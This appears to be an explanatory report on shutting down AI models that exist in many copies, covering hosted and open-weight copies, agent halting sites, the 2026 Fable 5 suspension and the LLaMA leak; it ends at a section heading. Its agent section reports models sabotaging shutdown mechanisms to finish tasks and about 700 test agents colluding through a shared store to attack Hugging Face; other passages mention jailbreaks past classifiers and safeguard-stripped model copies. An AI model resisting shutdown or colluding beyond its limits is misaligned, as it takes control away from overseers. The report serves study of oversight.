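# Shutting down AI systems that others have adopted: whether the copies can be deleted, and who bears the cost

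## What does it mean to shut down an AI system that exists in many copies?

Shutting down an AI system means ending its use, for a few days or for good. One person can shut down most machines by cutting the power, but an AI model is a file, and there can be copies on the servers of the company that trained it, with cloud firms that resell it, on customers' own machines, and on strangers' laptops. Ending its use everywhere requires separate action by all these parties, some of whom have never dealt with each other, and some may succeed while others fail.

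The file holds the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of advanced models, describes these as the numerical parameters "that define a model's behaviour". During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers, at great expense, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who has the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

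Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta offers for download, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is 810 gigabytes. It fits on one consumer hard drive and takes just under two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Running a large model takes much more hardware than storing it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 without servers, even when each weight is compressed to one byte. At two bytes per weight, the figure rises to $300,000. Engineers can lower the cost by storing each weight with less precision, removing some weights, or training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). One distilled version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1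 runs on a personal computer. Hardware therefore limits who can run the largest models at full strength, but it hardly limits who can keep copies of them.

A copy is a stored set of weights, whether or not anything is running. An instance is a running process in which a server loads the weights into memory and answers requests. Many instances can run from one copy. Stopping an instance clears the memory but does not delete the stored file, so the operator can start another instance at any time.

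A derivative is a model made from another model, for instance by further training (fine-tuning), compression or merging. It usually has its own complete file, so it can still run if every copy of the original is deleted. Some forms of fine-tuning that use little compute produce only a small add-on, which can't run without the original, but whoever made the add-on normally has a copy of the original too.

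Developers decide how much control to keep over a model's copies. A hosted model stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and customers send it requests over a network. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also treats open release as irreversible.

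### The parties

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model and is the first to release it. A host is a cloud company or model library that stores or serves copies for others. An adopter is anyone who runs the model or builds on it. EU law distinguishes between deployers, who use a system under their own authority, and downstream providers, who build a model into a system of their own. An end user, such as a bank customer typing into an adopter's chat window, may not know which model is answering. The public authorities in the EU are national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

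The roles overlap. A cloud company that trains its own models is both developer and host, and a firm can adopt one model while developing another.

### Suspension, retirement, withdrawal, recall, deletion

People don't distinguish between these acts in everyday talk or in real disputes. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to "suspend" foreign nationals' access to two of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) uses "disable" and "recalling" for the same event. "Suspend" was the accurate word, since Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that one of the two models, Fable 5, had returned by 1 July. A suspension is a shutdown that whoever orders it intends to be temporary, which requires somebody to keep the weights.

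Retirement is the planned and announced end of service for an older model. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works but has a recommended replacement and a retirement date. Once the model is "retired", requests to it fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

The weights still exist after all this. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could offer them again. It retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number, but storing the weights is cheap by comparison. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation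 commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the EU AI Act's definitions, defines both withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal (point 17) is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system "in the supply chain being made available on the market", so it doesn't affect systems already in use. A recall (point 16) is any measure that aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. The amended version of the Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, keeps the same wording for both.

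Both definitions depend on what a measure is meant to achieve, so a recall that half the deployers ignore is still a recall. Neither mentions destroying anything, so a deployer who switches the system off but keeps the file has disabled its use, which is enough. The phrase about returning a system to its provider suits a physical product better than a file, because someone who sends a file still has it afterward.

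The definitions also refer to AI systems, while the Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as something that can be built into many systems. Recalling one hiring tool would leave the same model running in other products. And a person who runs a model at home for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so that copy may fall outside the recall definition.

An AI system can be recalled without being switched off. In *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, Tartaro adapted an international guideline on consumer-product recalls to AI and concluded that a recall of cloud software may consist of remote deactivation, a patch, a return to an earlier version or a restriction on who has access. He also wants organisations to keep records good enough to find every instance in use, with its location and the party responsible for it. A developer can do that for a model on its own servers,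 but no such record exists for a model the public can download. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer can no longer see how a model is used once its weights are released.

Deletion means destroying the weights so that nobody can run that copy again. (A deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is a legal order to destroy a model because its developer built it unlawfully.) O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for responding to AI incidents, already kept it apart from milder steps. Under the heading of shutdown they listed:

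- pulling a model from the market;
- cutting power to the part of the data centre that runs it;
- decommissioning it, which can include erasing data or physically destroying equipment;
- forbidding redeployment until an independent review approves it.

They confined the plan to models whose access the developer or another upstream party controls, and called such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open ones.

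The difference between a switched-off model and a deleted one matters most when the model itself is the danger. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's promise to keep its old weights and imagines a model dangerous enough for the company to shut it down in a hurry. Someone could steal the stored weights afterwards, or an AI could smuggle them out, so he thinks Anthropic should break the promise in a severe enough case. That seems right for the case he describes, but it is unlike an ordinary retirement, where keeping the weights does little harm and lets the company reverse a mistake.

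### One model in five settings

Copies of a model can exist in several settings, and the differences between them are easiest to see with one hypothetical model, M. Its developer runs M on its own servers and sells access. A cloud reseller also offers M, using its own copy. A hospital group runs M under licence on machines in its basement because it does not want patient records to leave the building. The developer has also put M's weights in a public model library. A small software firm downloaded them, trained them further on court judgments and published the result as M-Legal. Each of these five settings exists in practice, but few real models are in all of them at once, since a developer that makes its money by selling access has little reason to give the weights away.

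| Setting | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the running instances | Who can delete the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud reseller | Reseller | Reseller; the developer only through its contract with the reseller | Reseller |
| Adopter's own servers, under licence | Adopter | Adopter; the developer only if the software depends on the developer's servers, or by enforcing the licence | Adopter |
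| Public download | The library and every downloader | Each downloader; also the cloud company, if the downloader rents its machines | Each downloader for its own copy; the library for the one it offers |
| Third party's derivative | The derivative's maker and everyone who has downloaded it | Each holder; also the cloud company, if the holder rents its machines | Each holder for its own copy |

A cloud service can hold its own copy of a model that the developer cannot access, as in the second row. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which sells access to other companies' models, keeps a separate account for each model provider in each region. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon's staff own and operate these accounts, put a "deep copy" of the provider's software into them after delivery, and give the provider no access.

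Some cloud arrangements work differently. Anthropic operates one version of its service on Google Cloud and Google manages another, and partners set retirement dates only on the platforms they operate. The same cloud can therefore belong in the first or second row of the table. This is why Claude Haiku 3 had two shutdown dates. Anthropic retired the model on its own platforms on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gave 23 August as the shutdown date, and existing customers could keep using it there until then.

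The developer has little more than a contract to control the copy of M in the hospital's basement. Solaiman and colleagues list as an advantage of local hosting that the adopter always has the same version of the model, "with no external dependencies". Adopters value this because no outsider can take the model away overnight, but it also makes M harder for a developer or regulator to stop.

The public download gives more people control over copies of M, though control is spread less evenly than it appears in the table. Tse and colleagues note that serving or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise. A downloader without suitable machines has to rent them, and the rental company can stop the instance, even if the downloader has another copy of the file at home. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, so M-Legal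 may be the version that most needs stopping, and M's developer may not know that it exists.

Now suppose the developer discovers a dangerous flaw in M. It removes M from the library, and both it and the reseller stop selling access to new customers. The withdrawal succeeds, at least until someone who downloaded the file posts it elsewhere, but the hospital's copy keeps running and M-Legal keeps drafting contracts. A recall could go better or worse than the withdrawal. For example, the hospital and the reseller might both switch M off within the day while the library is slow to respond and keeps giving the file to new users. Even then, nobody would have deleted M, because the hospital and the reseller would still have the weights on their disks.

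The developer could also erase every copy in its own possession. This would be a poor remedy, because the other copies would keep running and the developer would lose its best means of studying the flaw. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a company seeks out a copy of someone else's leaked model to train its own defences against it.

### Stopping a copy and paying for it

Each of these acts burdens someone. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* describes a small and peaceful example. Anthropic's decision to retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 created work for Make's customers, who use its service to run automated workflows, some of which call Claude. Before the retirement, Make warned these customers that any workflow using either model would fail after 15 June and that they should replace the model themselves.

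A shutdown does more harm when users have less notice and more at stake. O'Brien and colleagues expected a full shutdown to hurt downstream users more than a targeted restriction would, breaking their applications and, in some industries, causing deaths. They thought the developer would also lose customers to competitors, which might make it slow to act. But the developer's losses are not necessarily proportional to its customers' losses.

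Which copies can be deleted is therefore tied to who bears the cost. When the developer or the reseller stops M, much of the cost falls on adopters who had no say. When M runs in the hospital's basement or on a downloader's own machine, whoever can stop it would also bear the cost, in lost work and replacement systems, while much of the benefit might go to strangers, so they have good reason to wait. Copies outside the developer's reach stop running only if their holders choose to stop them or are compelled to, and a hospital that must find the money for a substitute before it can switch M off will take longer to choose.

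## What happens when a developer switches off a model it hosts?

A hosted model is the easiest kind to stop because the developer can end its use by refusing customers' requests, without having to find copies or persuade adopters to act. But developers often want to stop only some users or uses, and a shutdown may interrupt a customer's software halfway through a job.

### Measures short of a shutdown

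The plan that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2023 gave developers a range of measures between leaving a model alone and turning it off. Three years is a long time in this field, but their five categories still cover most of what a developer can do:

- user restrictions: blocking particular people or groups, or keeping a list of approved users (an allowlist) who retain access when everyone else loses it;
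- access limits: capping the number of prompts per hour, of end users, or of applications that customers can build on the model;
- capability limits: filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the text that the model can take into account at once, ending customers' ability to fine-tune it, or restricting how far it can set itself new sub-goals;
- use-case limits: banning high-stakes applications, offering only a narrower version of the model, or cutting its access to tools such as a web browser;
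- full shutdown, which can go as far as destroying the weights.

A developer can combine these measures, for instance by limiting the model's autonomy only in high-stakes applications. It can also set some of them to trigger automatically, in case a failure develops faster than people can decide what to do.

O'Brien and colleagues invented two scenarios to explain the choice. In one, a company raises the hourly prompt limit on its Model A, and users discover that this makes autonomous agents practical. Journalists then find such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores a limit for everyone except the safety-critical customers it had already allowlisted, such as emergency services and energy firms. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking.

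In the other scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past the filters on Model C, which starts to give out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Model C's developer decides against keeping approved customers connected, because the attackers might break into their accounts. It cuts everyone off and helps customers move to weaker systems or human operators, starting with safety-critical customers.

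An allowlist's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer knows who is behind each account. O'Brien and colleagues noted that developers can identify their paying customers fairly easily but may struggle to identify the people who use an application a customer has built. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in June 2026.

They also worried that companies would become less willing to switch off a model as a last resort. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta had pulled its science model Galactica within three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it.

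By September 2026 much of the technology for the milder measures was in commercial use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring a model in use, verifying what is running and enforcing limits on it. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in production. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two. They describe whether the technology exists, not whether a regulator could rely on it. The bigger limitation is that the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of the company running the model. Ansari found none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

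### Six places to halt an agent

When a person is chatting with a hosted model, switching it off ends the conversation and does little else. An AI agent is harder to switch off because it combines a model with a program that lets it act, for example by running code, sending email or paying for things. The model only produces text. If it writes an instruction to send an email, the program, which has the account's password, sends it. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers, so the program can keep running after the developer switches off the model.

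The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists six sites at which someone can halt such a system.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What survives a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions that the model has already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Adopter | The program, which may retry, switch to another tool or find another route |
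| The server on which the program runs | Adopter or its cloud company | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program too, if someone starts it again elsewhere |
| The servers on which the model runs | Developer | The program, with requests to its tools already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Work on processors that a company already has, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
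| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere; the logs may not survive |

The developer controls only two of the six sites where the agent can be halted, the model's output and the model's servers. Suppose a travel agency uses an agent to rebook 300 passengers after a strike, and the developer switches the model off partway through. The agency's program has already paid for 120 new tickets. It then buys ten more, because it already holds the instructions for them and can carry them out without the model. The other 170 passengers have no new ticket, and if the program cancelled the old bookings before buying new ones, some of them may have no ticket at all. The agency could have prevented the last ten purchases by shutting down its own server as well. But a halt at any of the six sites would not reverse the first 120 payments, and the agency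 would have to ask the airlines for refunds.

The agency is also the only party that knows which passengers are stranded. An orderly stop depends on the adopter at least as much as on the developer, and the adopter needs some warning to manage it. Cutting the power is the crudest option, because it can corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what the agent had done.

Perez does not claim that the list is complete, and an incident in July 2026 suggests a possible seventh way to interrupt agents, which is to close the channel they use to communicate. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart from one another, but they began exchanging messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Some 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public library of models.

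An agent might also resist being shut down. Perez recounts experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those situations were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. The danger from a hosted model is smaller than either figure might suggest, because the text it writes to resist a shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. Whoever controls the program's passwords or network connection can revoke the passwords or cut the connection, whatever the model writes. Perez concludes that a shutdown must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, and the developer's ability to refuse requests is normally one of these.

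Agents can also stop too readily. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### What remains after the service ends

When a developer ends a service, the stored weights remain, along with any backups and any copy that a cloud partner holds. Records of the model's use can remain too. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). After an emergency stop, such records help investigators find out what the model did and for whom. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the weights and the usage data whenever the government ordered a stop.

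The adopters are left with something as well. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives that name to whatever persists in an institution after it has stopped using an AI system, and distinguishes six kinds:

- data debris: scores and classifications from the system that staff entered in the records as if they were facts;
- procedural debris: checklists, categories and escalation routes designed around the system;
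- capability debris: skills that employees lost while the system did the work;
- legitimacy debris: lasting damage to public trust in the institution;
- accountability debris: responsibility for the failure that nobody has accepted;
- equity debris: continuing harm to people whom the system wrongly excluded.

Frimpong thinks the debris persists partly because employees keep using the system's categories out of habit, as informal good practice, and partly because people who relied on the system would rather defend its decisions than take the blame for them.

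The evidence for this is uneven. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed an experimental tool that gave job applicants one to five stars. Amazon had trained it on a decade of hiring decisions, mostly in favour of men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon gave up the project, although a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. There is no independent account of whether Amazon's recruiters went on judging applicants as the tool had, and Frimpong acknowledges that any such effect is an inference.

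The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag claims as possible fraud, and it treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The affair pushed families into financial trouble, and youth-protection services removed children from these homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. These harms came from using the algorithm, so they are weak evidence about the effects of switching one off, but they do show that withdrawing a system doesn't undo the harm it has already caused.

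If a hosted model has been writing wrong codes into a hospital's patient records, its developer can prevent further entries by switching it off. But the developer has no access to the existing records, and the hospital may not be able to tell which entries are wrong. If the model was sound and the developer stopped it for some other reason, the records are fine, and the hospital's main problem is that its workflow is missing the step the model performed. Fable 5's customers were closer to this second situation.

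### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: how the models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic screened its use with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless cybersecurity requests too, as a safety margin. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected.

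On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House first asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and Anthropic refused, according to Politico's account as relayed by Digital Today. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the problem was limited and specific, according to the Reuters account in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

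According to a source at Anthropic, the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat". The export-control directive came afterwards, though some later accounts attach the 90-minute deadline to it. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* gives the correct order, reporting that Anthropic could remove the models in that time or face federal licensing restrictions.

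The models were still available when the 90 minutes ran out. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received the directive, which required it to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet shutting it down took nine hours from the telephone call and less than five from the legal order. Little of the delay before the order was due to technical difficulty, since Anthropic could have refused requests at any time that day and chose not to until the law required it.

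The cloud services that resell Anthropic's models lost them too. This is a safe inference from Anthropic's promise on 30 June to "re-enable" Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services. Anthropic did not specify in its two statements when each reseller stopped, so there is firm evidence of a shutdown within hours only for Anthropic's own service.

The government's directive barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

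Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government had ordered a user restriction, and Anthropic lacked the information needed to apply one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality. For a consumer service, that could mean checking the identity documents of millions of people. Checking nationality would be harder still where the developer's customer is another company and neither the developer nor the cloud provider knows who the end users are.

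### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government's stated ground was national security. Bove reported that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and misuse them. The directive gave Anthropic no details, and Perez notes that the government has neither published it nor stated its legal basis. Other reported motives were concern about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026) and officials' complaint, quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard rival models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

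Anthropic objected the same evening. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and it had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Narrow jailbreaks exist for every company's models, and Anthropic argued that recalling models over them would halt nearly all of the industry's new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in statute.

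On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account, disclosing that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic had then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

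Anthropic was testing for an alleged fault in its own product and had a strong reason to want this result. The result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that computer security defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The government may know of something worse, but as long as it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell, and the directive's legitimacy stays in dispute.

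If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown may have achieved less than intended, because anyone who wanted the particular results in the Amazon report could have got them from a rival's model on the night Fable 5 went offline. The official would presumably answer that a user who can get past the safeguards once might also reach abilities that only a Mythos-level model has. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no such abilities.

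### The return

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

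The dispute ended with a capability limit, a far milder measure than the shutdown it replaced. Anthropic had no classifier ready to impose such a limit on 12 June. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access when officials first raised it.

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore it to a limited group, which Bove puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could give access selectively this time because the government approved named organisations, so the company did not have to check the citizenship of individual members of the public. It had also only ever offered Mythos 5 to partners it had chosen.

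The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Customers of the three cloud companies got it soon afterwards. Counting from the evening of 12 June, Fable 5 was offline for a little over 18 days. Bove calls this a two-week standoff, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, puts it at about three weeks. Some web pages wrongly say that Fable 5 came back on 18 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that the model had been offline for 15 days and that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to approve its return.

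Anthropic did not delete the models. In both statements it wrote only about access, and the Fable 5 that returned on 1 July was the same model with one more classifier in front of it.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement, allowing the models to return, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks it works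 for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have given both sides more specific criteria to argue about.

According to Perez, existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of return in stages, with each step tied to evidence. There were no such rules for the June episode either, so Anthropic and several government departments worked out the conditions as they went, while customers did not know when, or whether, the model would be back.

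### What customers lost, and what they got back

Unlike the retirement of an older model, this shutdown came without notice. Axios reported that developers found automated work frozen mid-task on 12 June, and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. As one would expect from Perez's list of sites, when Anthropic stopped the model, its customers were left with programs that had no model to call and jobs they had to finish or undo themselves.

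The shutdown of Fable 5 could have been considerably more disruptive. The model had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models while they looked for something better. Early users did value it. In testing before the release, the payments company Stripe had used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand. But adopters that lose a tool after three days still remember how they worked without it. If the government had acted a year later, many more workflows would have stopped.

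Acting before release would have been less disruptive. In the same month, Sobhan notes, it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI began with a limited preview. That annoyed OpenAI and disappointed people who were waiting for the model, but it can't have broken any software, because nobody had yet built any that depended on GPT-5.6.

Anthropic had offered Fable 5 at no extra cost on several paid plans until 22 June, but the shutdown ended the offer on the fourth of its fourteen days. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided that they cancelled by 20 June. The evidence for this is weak, because the site itself labels the item a vendor claim and neither of Anthropic's two main statements mentions refunds. If the report is accurate, the deadline to cancel came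 ten days before subscribers could know that Fable 5 was coming back.

When the model came back, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted that this was a shorter period than Anthropic had first promised. After complaints online, Anthropic extended it to 12 July (Android Authority, 2026) and later to 19 July, the date in its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. Subscribers ended up with more days than in the original offer, though the usage cap makes the two hard to compare. The extra days didn't help anyone who had needed the model in the second half of June.

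From 20 July, the more expensive plans, Max and Team Premium, permanently included Fable 5 at half of their usage limits. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans got a one-time $100 credit, then had to pay by usage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, the credit was unlikely to last long, and regular limits fell by a third on the same day.

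Anthropic presented the credit as a way to ease the move to paid usage. Simon Willison, a programmer and independent commentator on AI tools, attributed the decision to keep Fable 5 in the subscriptions to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. These terms should therefore not be read as compensation for the shutdown. Anthropic apologised to customers for the shutdown on 12 June and thanked them for their patience on 30 June, but it offered nothing in either statement for the hours that adopters had spent rescuing unfinished work and moving to another model.

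## Can copies that others have downloaded be deleted?

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because the model ran only on Anthropic's servers and those of its cloud partners. A developer that has published a model's weights can remove the file from the library that offers it, but everyone who has already downloaded the file keeps a working copy, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are.

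### After the release

Suppose the developer of M, the hypothetical model from the first section, finds a dangerous flaw three days after putting M in a public library, and removes M within the hour. Nobody can download M from that page any more, but people who already have copies keep them. Those copies still work without a connection to the developer or the internet, because the software that runs M reads the weights from the user's disk. According to NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open models by the US government's telecommunications agency, developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them.

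Some downloaders will upload M again, to the same library from another account or to a different site. Each upload's host can still remove it, but the developer has to find the uploads one at a time, and anyone with the file can put up a new one.

Other people will share M peer-to-peer. In BitTorrent, the best-known system of this kind, people who have pieces of a file send them to those who don't, so there is no central server whose owner could receive a takedown notice. A website can delete the link that starts the download, but people can still send each other the link in a message, since it is only a line of text. Some developers release their own models this way, as the French company Mistral did with Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. Solaiman and colleagues also mention USB sticks, whose contents no host can take down.

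Volunteers will also compress M so that it runs on cheaper machines. At half a byte per weight, for instance, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B shrinks from 810 gigabytes to about 200. Each compressed version is a new file, often in a new format and under a new name. M-Legal, the version fine-tuned on court judgments, is also a different file. A host that searches only for M's original file will not find the compressed versions or M-Legal.

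A takedown can still reach downloaders who rent machines to run M. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so legal demands may work better against them. However, cloud companies don't routinely inspect what customers run on rented machines, and a compressed version that fits on a desktop computer can run without a cloud company.

### The number of copies

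Download counts give a rough idea of the scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. At that average rate, if a developer took three hours to remove the file, people would download it about 12,000 times before it was gone. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) reports a total of 4.3 million downloads in 30 days for fifteen notable models released between 16 June and 14 July 2026.

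Neither figure is a count of copies. One company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, so a model probably has far fewer holders than downloads. But the figure for the fifteen models covers only their original pages, so it leaves out re-uploads, compressed versions and copies that people share in other ways.

People also quickly make modified versions of open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed had appeared since its release. Casper and colleagues put the number of such versions across all open text models in the thousands. If OpenAI withdrew gpt-oss, the people who had removed its safeguards would be among the least likely to delete their copies.

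### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The security news site CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents. Someone had also proposed adding one of the links to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

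Meta then asked hosts to remove what they could. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member posting as osanseviero told users that Meta had asked for one page to be removed, and invited both sides to discuss the matter in public. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

The best-documented request is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a firm acting for Meta sent to GitHub on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. The firm alleged that a repository called llama-dl hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. Other GitHub users had made forks of this repository, which are copies that stay linked to the original within GitHub. The firm said it had reviewed a representative number of forks and believed that all or most of them infringed Meta's rights.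 GitHub then applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

One letter was enough to take down 403 repositories partly because GitHub had a record of how they were related. Nobody has a similar record of the people who downloaded LLaMA through a torrent. GitHub also accepted a claim about all the forks from someone who had looked at only some of them, which made the process quick but can lead to the removal of repositories whose owners have done nothing wrong.

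The user who received the takedown notice filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material, and GitHub restored it, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that GitHub waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice, then restores the material unless the copyright owner has started legal action. Meta apparently took none, so no court decided whether the notice was justified. Meta has since released most of its Llama models openly, and presumably has little reason to pursue copies of the first one.

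### WizardLM-2 and two removals in 2026

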